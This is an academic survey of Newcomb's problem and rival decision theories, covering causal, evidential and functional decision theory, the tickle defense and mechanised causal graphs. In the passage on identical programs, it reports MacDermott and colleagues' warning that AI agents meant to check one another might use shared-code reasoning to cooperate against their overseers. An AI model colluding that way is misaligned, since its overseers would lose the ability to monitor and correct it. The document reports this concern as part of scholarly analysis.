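The notation do(A) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* uses it for the weights in CDT. Suppose that half of all participants have a one-boxing character and half have a two-boxing character. The predictor always detects a participant's character, and 90 percent of each group act in character. The probability that the box is full is then 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, but it is 0.5 after an intervention that sets either choice. The conditional probabilities again give expected payoffs of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, but the interventional probabilities give $500,000 and $501,000.

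These results depend on the graph. Wolfgang Spohn, for example, argues that causal decision theory leads to one-boxing.

### An act that both causes and indicates

The purpose of the disconnection principle is clearer when an act both influences an outcome and indicates how it will turn out than in Newcomb's problem. There, the choice has no effect on the contents of the box, so the principle can look like a rule for ignoring correlations.

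Suppose that a disease has a mild form and a severe form, and that a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 in both:

| | Mild form | Severe form |
|---|---|---|
| Take the treatment | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Refuse it | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The severe form also makes patients more inclined to accept treatment, so that 80 percent of takers have it, compared with 20 percent of refusers. A patient must choose without knowing which form he has, and nothing he notices about himself tells him. He cares only about recovering, and the treatment has no cost. The conditional probabilities are:

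P(recovery | take) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48

P(recovery | refuse) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52

By Jeffrey's rule, he should refuse a treatment that would help him whichever form he has. Taking it raises his chance of recovery by 0.2. But taking it is also evidence that he has the severe form. It raises the probability of that form by 0.6, and recovery is 0.4 less likely in that form. The probability of recovery is therefore 0.04 lower given that he takes the treatment than given that he refuses it, since 0.2 − (0.6 × 0.4) = −0.04.

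If the patient follows the disconnection principle, he assigns the severe form the same probability s for both acts. His chance of recovery is then 0.8 − 0.4s if he takes the treatment and 0.6 − 0.4s if he refuses it, so treatment is better by 0.2 for every value of s.

Researchers would find the same difference in a randomized trial, where assigning the treatment by lot removes the influence of severity on who takes it. If half the patients in each group had the severe form, 60 percent of the treated patients and 40 percent of the untreated ones would recover. A defender of Jeffrey's rule can correctly reply that a patient who chooses for himself is not in a trial, and that 0.48 is the right estimate of his chance of recovery if he takes the treatment. But the patient wants to recover, and refusing the treatment would lower his chance of doing so.

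### Why hold the past fixed

In *Paradox lost*, Huemer (2018) argues that expected utility, correctly interpreted, supports taking both boxes. If he is right, expected utility never conflicted with dominance, because one-boxers were using the wrong probabilities. But a one-boxer can equally claim that conditional probabilities are the correct ones to use, so the two-boxer needs a reason to hold the past fixed.

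One reason is that deliberation concerns what the agent can still influence. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents this argument using Newcomb's problem. The participant gets the contents of the opaque box whichever act he chooses, and those contents are already settled, so he controls only whether he also gets the $1,000. Taking only the opaque box would be good news, because it would indicate that the million is there, but it would not cause the million to be there. Lewis complained that an agent who follows a non-causal theory manages the news about matters beyond his control.

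The agent can still believe that his character shaped both the choice and the forecast, because he treats the choice as independent of its causes only when he compares his options, not when he explains what he did. This policy is not always safe. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a bet on a past state of the world that leads causal decision theorists to choose a certain loss.

Stern's example of a football coach suggests why people compare options this way. Pete Carroll's Seattle Seahawks lost the 2015 Super Bowl after he called a pass on their last offensive play. If Carroll wants to make better calls, he should study the recording and ask what a run would have led to from the position his team was actually in, because the answer will be useful the next time he faces a similar position. He should not ask what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run. Arbital's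 *Newcomb's Problem* describes the causal agent as comparing options in the same way, leaving everything before the act as it was.

A choice only partly resembles an intervention in this respect. An experimenter who assigns treatment by lot removes the influence of severity on who gets treated, whereas the Newcomb participant's character still influences what he does. A one-boxer can object that the participant should not calculate as if it didn't. The two-boxer replies that he is comparing the differences his acts would make, not predicting which act he will choose. The coach's example supports comparing acts this way in ordinary decisions, but there nobody has rewarded the agent in advance for the choice he is about to make.

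*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents the two-boxer's most persuasive argument. The participant has a friend who helped fill the boxes and knows what is in the opaque one. They have agreed on a secret signal that will tell him which choice would be better for him. If the opaque box is empty, she will signal him to take both, so that he gets at least the $1,000. She will give the same signal if it contains the million. He therefore knows her advice without seeing the signal, and it seems he should follow it even if no such friend exists.

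A one-boxer must reject the advice he knows a fully informed, well-meaning friend would give him, which is to take both boxes. His ignorance of what is in the opaque box is no excuse, because her advice would be the same whatever it contained. He can reply that she ranks his options separately for each possible content of the box, while he ranks them by what each would probably bring him. But if she told him what was in the box, he would agree with her, since even by Jeffrey's rule someone who knows the contents should take the extra money.

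A follower of EDT therefore has an odd attitude to information. One exercise in the chapter is to show that he would pay £500 not to learn what is in the box. The demon is right 95 percent of the time. If he stays ignorant, he will take one box and can expect £950,000. If he learns the contents, he will take both boxes, and given that he takes both, he can expect only £51,000. So he would pay much more than £500 to remain ignorant, even though learning what is in the box would not change the amount in it.

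A one-boxer can accept this consequence. He would regard hearing the answer as bad news, because it would lead him to take both boxes, and people who take both rarely find the million. The friend argument does not prove him inconsistent, but it shows that he must value ignorance for what it indicates rather than for anything it would change, a drawback that the two-boxer avoids.

### Dorst's objection to counterfactuals

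These arguments support holding fixed what the agent cannot influence, but they do not establish that Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals are the right way to do so. Gibbard and Harper call a state causally independent of a choice between A and B when it would obtain under both acts or under neither. Dorst argues that this definition gives the wrong answers.

His simplest counterexample involves no predictor. Suppose that today is Dorst's only chance ever to visit the zoo, and consider the state of being one year away from going to the zoo. He would have been in that state a year ago if he went today, but not if he stayed at home. Gibbard and Harper's definition therefore implies that whether he was in that state last year depends causally on his choice today.

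Lewis's version excludes this example because it requires states to describe occurrences distinct from the agent's choice, and being a year away from a visit is not distinct from making the visit. But the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem are distinct from the choice, so this restriction does not answer Dorst's argument about that problem.

In that argument, Dorst claims that a reliable predictor must be right in nearly all the nearby possible worlds where the agent faces the choice, as well as in the actual one. If she were often wrong in nearby worlds, the agent would have no reason to trust her, since for all he knows he is in one of them. But if she is right in all the nearby worlds, the box is full in the nearest world where the agent takes one box and empty in the nearest world where he takes both. Dorst sets the utility of the million at 100 and of the thousand at 10. Gibbard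 and Harper's own formula then gives one-boxing an expected utility of 100 and two-boxing 10.

A two-boxer can reply, as Lewis could to Viger and colleagues, that a reliable predictor may still be wrong in a merely imagined case. The agent trusts the predictor because she is right in nearly every world he thinks might be his own. A world with the same past but a different choice may closely resemble one of these, but he thinks it very unlikely to be actual.

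This reply saves the formula only if similarity means having the same past. The two-boxer cannot defend that reading of similarity by appealing to counterfactuals in general, since people do use backtracking ones. He has to say that decisions call for counterfactuals that respect causal influence. His argument then depends on causal beliefs. The interventionist version has the advantage of stating those beliefs openly in the graph, but it cannot help to explain what causation is. Lewis had hoped to explain causal dependence through counterfactuals, and Stern reports that many recent authors have given up that ambition.

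### Which probability to hold fixed

All three versions use the agent's present probability for each state that he cannot influence, but this probability may change while he deliberates. *Can you control the past?* illustrates this with a participant who is 1 percent confident that the opaque box contains the million. By the disconnection principle, one-boxing is worth $10,000 to him and two-boxing $11,000. As he becomes more confident that he will take both boxes, he gains evidence that the opaque box is empty, and it is unclear whether he should recalculate. In Newcomb's problem, recalculating would not change which option is better, because both values would fall by the same amount. It would not change the ranking in the treatment example either, where the better option always leads by 0.2.

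In Gibbard and Harper's story "Death in Damascus", recalculating can reverse the ranking of the options. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted where the man will be and decided to go there. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and he will survive only if Death goes to the other city. Suppose Death's predictions are right 90 percent of the time whichever city the man chooses, surviving has a utility of 100 and dying 0, and the journey reduces utility by 10.

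| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Travel to Aleppo | 90 | −10 |

Let q be the man's probability that Death is going to Aleppo. By the disconnection principle, staying is worth 100q and traveling is worth 90 − 100q, so he should travel if q is below 0.45 and stay if it is above. But q depends on what he expects to do. If x is his probability that he will travel, then q = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

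| Probability that he will travel (x) | Probability that Death goes to Aleppo (q) | Value of staying | Value of traveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 26 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 82 | 8 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | 45 | 45 |

When he expects to stay, traveling looks much better, but once he is nearly sure that he will travel, staying looks much better. This reversal does not occur under Jeffrey's rule. Staying gives him a 10 percent chance of survival, for an expected utility of 10. Traveling gives him the same chance, but the journey lowers the expected utility by 10, to 0. By this rule, he should stay.

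Causal decision theorists have replied that he should keep deliberating until his credences settle. Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, reviews this approach, which began with Brian Skyrms. The agent calculates the values of his options and becomes somewhat more confident, though not certain, that he will choose the better one. He then updates his other probabilities, calculates again, and continues until nothing changes. In appendices to Harper's chapter, Skyrms shows that the process converges in cases like this if the adjustments are continuous or small enough. In the example, it ends when x is 0.4375 and both options are worth 45.

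Joyce holds that an agent should wait to act on his estimates until they reflect all the relevant evidence freely available to him, which includes his own leanings. Ignoring them would be like playing blackjack without looking at one's face-down card.

Joyce applies this rule to a person who has a gun aimed at a despot. Killing the despot would be worth 10, missing −30 because the despot would take revenge, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens the nerve but makes the hand shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while one in ten of the others shoots and always hits. At the start, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so it looks better than holding fire. But leaning toward shooting is evidence of the lesion. The person's credences settle when the probability of the lesion is 0.25, and shooting is then worth 0. Jeffrey's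 rule instead uses the probability of the lesion given that he shoots, which is 0.16/0.24, or two thirds. That makes shooting worth about −16.7, so he should clearly hold fire.

Once the agent's credences have settled, he knows which probabilities to use, but his options are tied. Joyce concludes that he may shoot, hold fire, or leave the choice to a chance device. Frank Arntzenius tentatively holds that decision theory evaluates only the agent's credences about his acts at the end of deliberation, not the acts themselves. Neither answer gives the man in Damascus a reason to save the cost of the journey. He also values each option at 45, even though he is 90 percent sure that Death will find him wherever he goes. A defender of the disconnection principle can reply that an agent in a hopeless situation will value his options this way if he counts only the difference he can make, because whichever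 city he is in, he would probably have survived in the other.

Difficulties remain even after an agent settles her credences. Spencer and Wells describe a predictor, the Frustrater, who divides $100 between boxes A and B and offers an agent a choice between box A, box B and an envelope containing $40. If he predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put all $100 in the other. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The expected contents of the two boxes always add up to $100, so by the disconnection principle at least one box is worth $50 or more to her, whatever her credences are, and she should never take the envelope. But she can expect to find little or nothing in whichever box she takes.

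Spencer and Wells conclude that she should take the envelope and that causal decision theory is wrong about this case, but they still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their argument depends on whether actual value, the value of the outcome an act would in fact produce, can guide the agent's choice. Their example does not refute the friend argument, for a similar reason. An informed friend would never advise taking the envelope, but the agent does not know which box the friend would recommend. In Newcomb's problem, the participant knows that the friend would tell him to take both.

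## Views between the two principles

A causal decision theorist can treat something earlier than the physical act, such as the agent's decision or the procedure that produced it, as independent of its causes. She can also treat the act itself this way but change her view of what it influences. Either way, causal reasoning can lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

If the agent sets only the act, and the act has no influence on the forecast, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, as before. If instead the probability of the million varies with whatever the agent sets, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about each kind of participant, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

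### Spohn's early decision

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn explains how he gave up two-boxing, which he had defended since 1976, without giving up causal decision theory. He distinguishes the act of taking one or both boxes from the decision that causes it. He uses "decision" to mean the agent's whole state of belief and desire, ending in an intention to act in a certain way.

In Spohn's graph, arrows run from the decision to both the act and the forecast, so the decision is their common cause. Every arrow points forward in time. If the agent sets the decision, the probabilities of the act and the forecast both change. Deciding to take one box is then worth $990,000, and deciding to take both is worth $11,000.

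The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a similar graph and reached the opposite conclusion. In his graph, an unknown earlier factor influences both the forecast and the decision, and the decision causes the act. An agent who knows her own decision learns nothing more about that factor from her act. The forecast then has the same probability whichever act she considers, so she should take both boxes.

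Self-knowledge does not have the same effect in Spohn's graph, because Spohn leaves the agent's certainty about her present decision out of the probabilities she uses to make it. If that certainty were included, she would learn nothing further about the forecast from her act, since she would already know her decision. Spohn thinks her belief about what she will do follows from her intention and plays no part in forming it.

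When the graph omits the decision, the act and the forecast remain correlated, and Spohn represents this correlation by an arrow from the act to the forecast. This "shadow arrow" means that the decision causes both, not that the act causes the earlier forecast. If the arrow ran from the forecast to the act instead, the usual step of deleting arrows into the act would remove it. But an effect of the decision that came after the act would keep its arrow from the act, and Spohn sees no reason why timing should make this difference.

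He does not let every correlation count in this way. If a gene caused both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking were harmless, he would advise someone who had the desire to go ahead and smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he would advise against having the desire, and so against smoking. The agent's own decision-making state produces the harm only in the second case.

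His clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the payment does not depend on whether you drink. By noon you will have nothing to gain from drinking, and since you can foresee this, it seems you can't form the intention.

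Spohn replies that a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The best decision is to drink, because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness, and the next day you carry it out. In his view, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so if you expect to decide again about the same act, you have not yet decided.

Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn, because the participant may not hear the rules until she is standing in front of the boxes. A decision made then comes too late to influence the forecast. Spohn answers that starting to deliberate late does not have to mean deciding late. She may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by deliberating, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

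The polar bear comparison makes it believable that the participant has a commitment she hasn't noticed, but it doesn't show that she decides what it is. If she has had the commitment for years and discovers it only when she faces the boxes, her deliberation only reveals what caused the forecast. Treating one-boxing as better for that reason looks like the evidential reasoning that Spohn rejects in the gene case. His argument works best for someone who had the chance to decide whether to one-box before the predictor examined her.

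### Burgess's two stages

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, bases his solution on that chance. He draws the dividing line at the moment when the predictor obtains the information she will use, which may be well before she fills the boxes. He argues that a person can influence whether the million goes into the box until that moment and should commit to one-boxing, but that afterwards the evidence supports taking both boxes.

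In the graph for the first stage, arrows run from the commitment to the predictor's information, and from there to the forecast and the box. Another runs from the commitment to the later act. The agent sets the commitment. If the predictor detects it 99 percent of the time and the agent always keeps it, the expected values are again $990,000 for committing to one-boxing and $11,000 for committing to two-boxing. In the second stage the agent sets only the act, so two-boxing is better by the usual $1,000.

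This advice seems to change halfway through. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, count Burgess among the causal decision theorists who accept that rational choice can be inconsistent over time. They object that a theory of rational choice cannot be right if it advises people to stop following it as soon as possible.

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle and concludes that a person can have a reason to intend an act but no reason to do it. This answers the charge of contradiction, because forming a commitment and taking a box are different acts with different effects. Spohn uses the same puzzle to argue that drinking the toxin is rational.

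Burgess's distinction leaves a practical difficulty, because a person who expects to change her mind in the second stage has not really committed herself, and a good predictor will notice. She needs a commitment strong enough to make her leave the $1,000 even when she has no reason to. If a participant first hears of the problem after the predictor has examined her, Burgess advises her to take both boxes.

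### Setting the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, also starts from the value of committing early. Someone who irrevocably resolves, before the forecast, to take only one box causes the predictor to fill that box. By contrast, if a gene causes both gum-chewing and throat abscesses, and chewing gum itself gives some protection, a person gains nothing by resolving in advance not to chew. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the two problems differ in structure, although in both the later act is only a sign of something it does not cause.

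Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory represents a decision as the output of an abstract computation. Functional decision theory (FDT), which he developed with Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on this idea. An agent's decision function is the set of rules that maps her beliefs and goals to an act. Under FDT, she should choose the act that would be best for her decision function to return.

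The difference from CDT lies in which variable the agent sets. If V is the value of the outcome and E its expectation, the two theories compare:

CDT: E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(output of the decision function = a))

In the FDT graph of Newcomb's problem, the output of the agent's decision function has one arrow to the act and another to the forecast, because the predictor has an accurate model of how she decides. Setting the output to "one box" makes the probability of the million 0.99, and "both boxes" makes it 0.01. The agent therefore compares expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000 and takes one box. An EDT agent uses the same numbers, but an FDT agent ignores correlations that don't run through her decision function. In the gum case, the function's output has no arrow to the gene, so she chews.

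Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the output and the forecast subjunctive dependence. If one working calculator gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048, another will too, even on the other side of the world, because both compute the same function. Neither answer causes the other. Subjunctive dependence includes causal dependence as a special case but excludes chance correlations, such as both calculators being pink.

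FDT therefore avoids Spohn's difficulty with timing. On Spohn's view, the decision is an event in the agent's life, so it must happen before the forecast to influence the forecast. The mathematical function that FDT uses has no date, so it doesn't matter when the participant first hears about the boxes.

An agent who follows FDT knows that she will take one box, so she is 99 percent sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to change her mind and collect the extra $1,000, because changing her mind would also be an output of her decision function. To imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine that the function returns "both boxes", in which case the predictor would have forecast this and left the box empty.

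This reply shows that FDT doesn't undermine itself in the way Burgess's advice seems to. But it won't persuade a two-boxer, who thinks the agent should imagine a different act while keeping the actual forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is like imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong answer while arithmetic stays the same. The two-boxer can accept the comparison, since someone who wants to know what depends on the display alone would imagine exactly that.

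### Two copies of one program

The difference between setting an act and setting a procedure is easiest to see with two identical computer programs. Suppose that both are deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same output, and that they run in separate places with exactly the same inputs. Each program cares only about its own money. It can send $1,000,000 to the other program, at no cost to itself, or take $1,000. The first program's payoffs are:

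| | The other program sends | The other program takes |
|---|---|---|
| Send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the same amounts as in Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between agents who think alike is a Newcomb problem. Setting only the first program's act means imagining that someone reaches into one machine and changes its output. This doesn't affect the other machine, so taking the $1,000 is better whatever that machine does. CDT therefore recommends taking it, and if both programs do so, each gets $1,000.

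Setting the procedure means imagining that the code returns something different on these inputs. Both machines run that code, so both outputs change. If it returns "send", each program receives $1,000,000, and if it returns "take", each receives $1,000. No signal passes between the machines, and the result would be the same if they were light-years apart. The payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0 could occur only if one machine malfunctioned.

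In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use graphs that pair each ordinary variable with another for the rule that governs it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule has one arrow to her act and another to the rule that governs the forecast. Under EDT, her act gives information about her rule, and so about the forecast. Under CDT, she intervenes physically, by setting the act and cutting the arrow into it from her rule. Under FDT, she intervenes logically, by setting the rule.

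These graphs show that FDT departs from CDT in two ways. It selects a rule without first taking account of what the agent has observed, which MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness. It also uses logical instead of physical causation. Either feature can occur without the other, and MacDermott and colleagues work out what each combination recommends. The middle column of the table covers a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. The agent now sees the million.

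| | Newcomb's problem | Million in view | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Send |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Take |
| FDT that uses observations | One box | Both boxes | Send |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Send |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Take |
| FDT | One box | One box | Send |

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the forecast physically depends on the agent's decision rule. It does not get the million in the case of the two programs because their shared source code is a common cause of both rules, so physically changing the rule in one machine does not affect the rule in the other.

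The middle column depends on updatelessness. An agent whose rule is to leave the $1,000 whenever she sees the million, and to take both boxes otherwise, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 before she looks. An agent who always takes both can expect $11,000. FDT evaluates the rule by what she can expect before she looks, so it recommends leaving the $1,000 even when she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result.

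MacDermott and colleagues think such cases matter more for AI systems than for people, because others can copy or inspect a system's source code or model weights. They also warn that agents meant to keep each other in check might use this kind of reasoning to cooperate against their overseers.

The programs also show FDT's main technical problem. A deterministic function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the code returns "send", then supposing that it returns "take" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, which is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions. They call the difficulty technical, not philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

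The comparison with a mathematician working with an unproved conjecture covers only part of the difficulty. The mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, but an agent who follows FDT may already know what her function returns and still have to work out what would follow if it returned something else.

MacDermott and colleagues raise a related objection about evidence. A researcher can estimate the probabilities for EDT by watching similar agents choose, and those for CDT by assigning acts at random, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignment. But nobody can yet say, even in principle, what observation or experiment would reveal the effects of changing a function's output everywhere at once. FDT therefore has to be given a graph of these dependencies. FDT gives a clear answer about two identical programs because the case specifies the graph, but much less guidance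 when a predictor has only studied a person's character.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, could probably replace FDT in practice. They think the two differ only in problems that may not be well defined. If they are right, an agent can get most of the benefits of FDT by applying the backtracking principle to rules instead of single acts.

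### Price's account of causal belief

The philosopher Huw Price keeps the act as the variable that the agent sets and reconsiders what it means for the act to cause something. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) begins with David Lewis's view of chance. Lewis held that a person who knows the chance of an event should normally be exactly that confident that it will happen. He made an exception for evidence that bypasses the chances, such as a reliable crystal ball. He also thought chance has to be understood partly through this role in guiding belief.

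Price argues that the exception conflicts with Lewis's two-boxing. Suppose you may take one of two bets on a fair coin. The first pays $100 on heads and the second pays $110 on heads. A crystal ball you trust shows the coin landing heads if you take the first bet and tails if you take the second. Your choice has no influence on the coin. If you go by the chances, the bets are worth $50 and $55, so you should take the second. If you go by the crystal ball, they are worth $100 and nothing, so you should take the first.

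Lewis could say that the ball should guide his expectations but not his choice. But he held that a person's degrees of belief count as hers because she is disposed to act on them, so it is awkward to exclude them from this choice.

Price's solution adapts Ned Hall's proposal about chance. Hall suggested that all evidence should count, so a crystal ball's predictions would be evidence of unusual chances rather than a reason to ignore the chances. Price applies the same idea to causation. For him, part of the definition of causal belief is that it constrains the conditional probabilities a rational agent uses when she chooses. On this view, her causal beliefs should reflect the evidence that her options provide while she deliberates. If taking one box is still strong evidence of the million at that point, she should regard the act as making a difference to whether she gets the million.

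In the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem, Price's graph therefore has an arrow from the act to the forecast. Setting the act to one-boxing rather than two-boxing raises the probability of the million from 0.01 to 0.99, so the agent should take one box. In more realistic versions, Price agrees with causal decision theorists that she should take both. An evidential theorist can also agree if the agent learns nothing about the forecast from her act beyond what she already knows about herself. The graph then has no such arrow, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

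EDT and CDT no longer conflict on this account, which raises the question of whether CDT is still useful. A later paper, *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, develops the same analogy with chance and allows that people can still use CDT to decide what to do in normal cases, where nobody doubts what causes what.

Price expects critics to call his proposal a verbal trick. A two-boxer can let him use the word "causation" as he likes, find another word for physical influence, and insist that only physical influence should guide choice. Nozick also ruled out influence backwards in time when he described the problem, and redefining "causation" does not change that stipulation.

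Price can reply that if physical influence can differ from what a person's options lead her to expect, the two-boxer must explain why it should matter to her when she chooses. On Price's account, causal beliefs matter because guiding such expectations is part of what makes them causal. The two-boxer can answer that a friend who knows what is in the box would always advise taking both. This reason to care about physical influence does not depend on the meaning of "cause", and Price's definition alone does not remove it.

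## Choices that only reveal a hidden cause

The main objection to the backtracking principle is that it seems to tell people to give up a harmless pleasure just to avoid bad news. The standard example is smoking. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that when the public learned in the 1950s that smokers had much higher rates of cancer, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke. In 1959, the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take such a hypothesis seriously. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers still use the hypothesis because it gives them a case like Newcomb's problem without a predictor.

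### The smoking case

In a hypothetical case, smoking is harmless and gives a man who enjoys it 10 units of utility, while a certain disease would reduce his utility by 1,000. An inherited predisposition always causes the disease, and nothing else causes it. The predisposition also makes people more likely to smoke, so the probability that the man has it is 0.8 given that he smokes and 0.2 given that he abstains.

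| | Has the predisposition | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −990 | 10 |
| Abstain | −1,000 | 0 |

By Jeffrey's rule, the values are:

EU(smoke) = 0.8 × (−990) + 0.2 × 10 = −790

EU(abstain) = 0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × 0 = −200

So by the backtracking principle, he should abstain. By the disconnection principle, the predisposition has the same probability p whether he smokes or abstains. Smoking is then worth 10 − 1,000p and abstaining −1,000p, so smoking is better by 10 whatever p is.

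Abstaining looks foolish because it would not change his genes. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a chapter by Arif Ahmed, reports that almost everyone thinks he should smoke. This makes the case more awkward for the backtracking principle than Newcomb's problem, where nearly a third of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favored one-boxing.

A follower of Jeffrey's rule could accept the conclusion and abstain. Ellery Eells, Ahmed and, at one time, Jeffrey argued instead that the rule doesn't require a person to abstain if he knows his own beliefs and desires.

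### The tickle defense

Philosophers call their argument the tickle defense, because in its simplest form the predisposition produces a feeling, or "tickle", that the chooser can notice. It runs as follows:

1. The predisposition leads people to smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke.
2. The chooser can tell whether he has the urge.
3. Once he has taken the urge into account, smoking is no further evidence of the predisposition.
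4. The disease is then equally probable given either act, so Jeffrey's rule recommends smoking.

Suppose 800 people would each get 10 units of pleasure from smoking, and half of them also feel an urge to smoke. Of those with the urge, 90 percent have the predisposition, compared with 10 percent of those without the urge.

| | Smokers | Predisposed smokers | Abstainers | Predisposed abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
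| Urge | 350 | 315 | 50 | 45 |
| No urge | 50 | 5 | 350 | 35 |
| Everyone | 400 | 320 | 400 | 80 |

In the whole population, 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of abstainers are predisposed, as in the original case. But a man who feels the urge should compare himself with others who feel it, and in that group 90 percent of both smokers and abstainers are predisposed. Smoking is therefore worth 10 − 900 = −890 to him, and abstaining is worth −900. If he feels no urge, the values are −90 and −100. Either way, smoking is better by 10. The disconnection principle gives the same figures because his probability of being predisposed is now the same for both acts.

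The urge itself is still bad news. But he has already had that news when he chooses, and he can't avoid it by abstaining.

### Hidden motives

David Lewis objected that people don't always know what they want, and he thought decision theory should be able to guide those who don't. If the man in the example can't tell whether he has the urge, his probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 again, and by Jeffrey's rule he should abstain.

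Even a little uncertainty brings the problem back, because the disease is a hundred times as bad as smoking is good. Suppose his impression of his own urge is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not he has it, and his mistakes have no other connection with smoking. If he seems to feel the urge, the probability of the predisposition is about 0.899 given smoking and 0.847 given abstaining, since abstaining is some evidence that his impression was wrong. The expected utility is then about −889 for smoking and −847 for abstaining. He would have to be right about his urges more than 99.8 percent of the time for smoking to have the higher expected utility under Jeffrey's rule. The forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* accepts the tickle defense for smoking, but grants that the example works again if people can't introspect perfectly.

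Eells gave the defense a broader basis in 1982. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Eells assumes that a common cause makes a rational person act by giving him beliefs and desires in light of which the act is best. Such a person doesn't need to notice any special feeling. If he knows what he believes and wants, he already has all the evidence about the common cause that his act could give him. Eells called this knowledge a metatickle.

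The metatickle removes the need for a recognizable urge but requires even more self-knowledge. Eells acknowledged this drawback, saying that a decision theory should ideally apply to "less sophisticated agents" as well (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*).

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed's defense of EDT also covers cases where the gene doesn't work through desire. Bas van Fraassen had suggested one in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. Ahmed replies that the person is then choosing whether to try to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, even if succeeding is, so by Jeffrey's rule the person should try. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* accepts this reply but rejects Ahmed's reasons for thinking that choosers must know their own desires.

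One of those reasons, for which Ahmed cites Paul Horwich, is that nobody could apply decision theory without knowing his own credences and utilities. The commentary answers that the theory requires a person to choose the act with the highest expected utility, but not to calculate expected utilities. Someone could consistently choose that act while knowing nothing about his own beliefs and desires.

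Ahmed also suggests that deliberation supplies the missing knowledge. If the man decides to smoke, he becomes confident that he will, and he learns about his desire from this. But by the time he is certain, he has already made up his mind, so the information comes too late to guide his choice. The expected utility of abstaining is also undefined at that point, because he gives abstaining a probability of zero. If he is only fairly confident that he will smoke, smoking is still bad news, and Jeffrey's rule makes the same recommendation as before.

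Another of Ahmed's arguments does not require full self-knowledge. Suppose the man knows that smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that this will be his reason if he abstains. Then abstaining shows only that he responds to bad news as EDT recommends. It gives him no evidence about his genes, so smoking cannot have been worse news after all.

The commentary answers with a case in which people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The chooser lacks the gene and cares more about avoiding cancer, but he doesn't know this about himself. He therefore doesn't know whether smoking would be worse news by his own standards, so Ahmed's argument doesn't apply. Yet abstaining would be excellent evidence that he lacks the gene, so EDT recommends it. However, a person would probably notice such a strong desire to smoke, and the commentary expresses some doubt that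 the case is coherent. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* avoids this difficulty by using robots that don't know their own utility functions. Half love smoking and half are indifferent to it. The post concedes that this is a bad design for an agent, but describes it as a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

### Jeffrey's revision

Jeffrey himself replied in 1981 that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires he has at the end of deliberation, not the ones he started with. He turned this into a rule that a person should make only ratifiable decisions. An option is ratifiable if, assuming the agent finally decides on it, performing it has at least as high an expected utility as performing any alternative.

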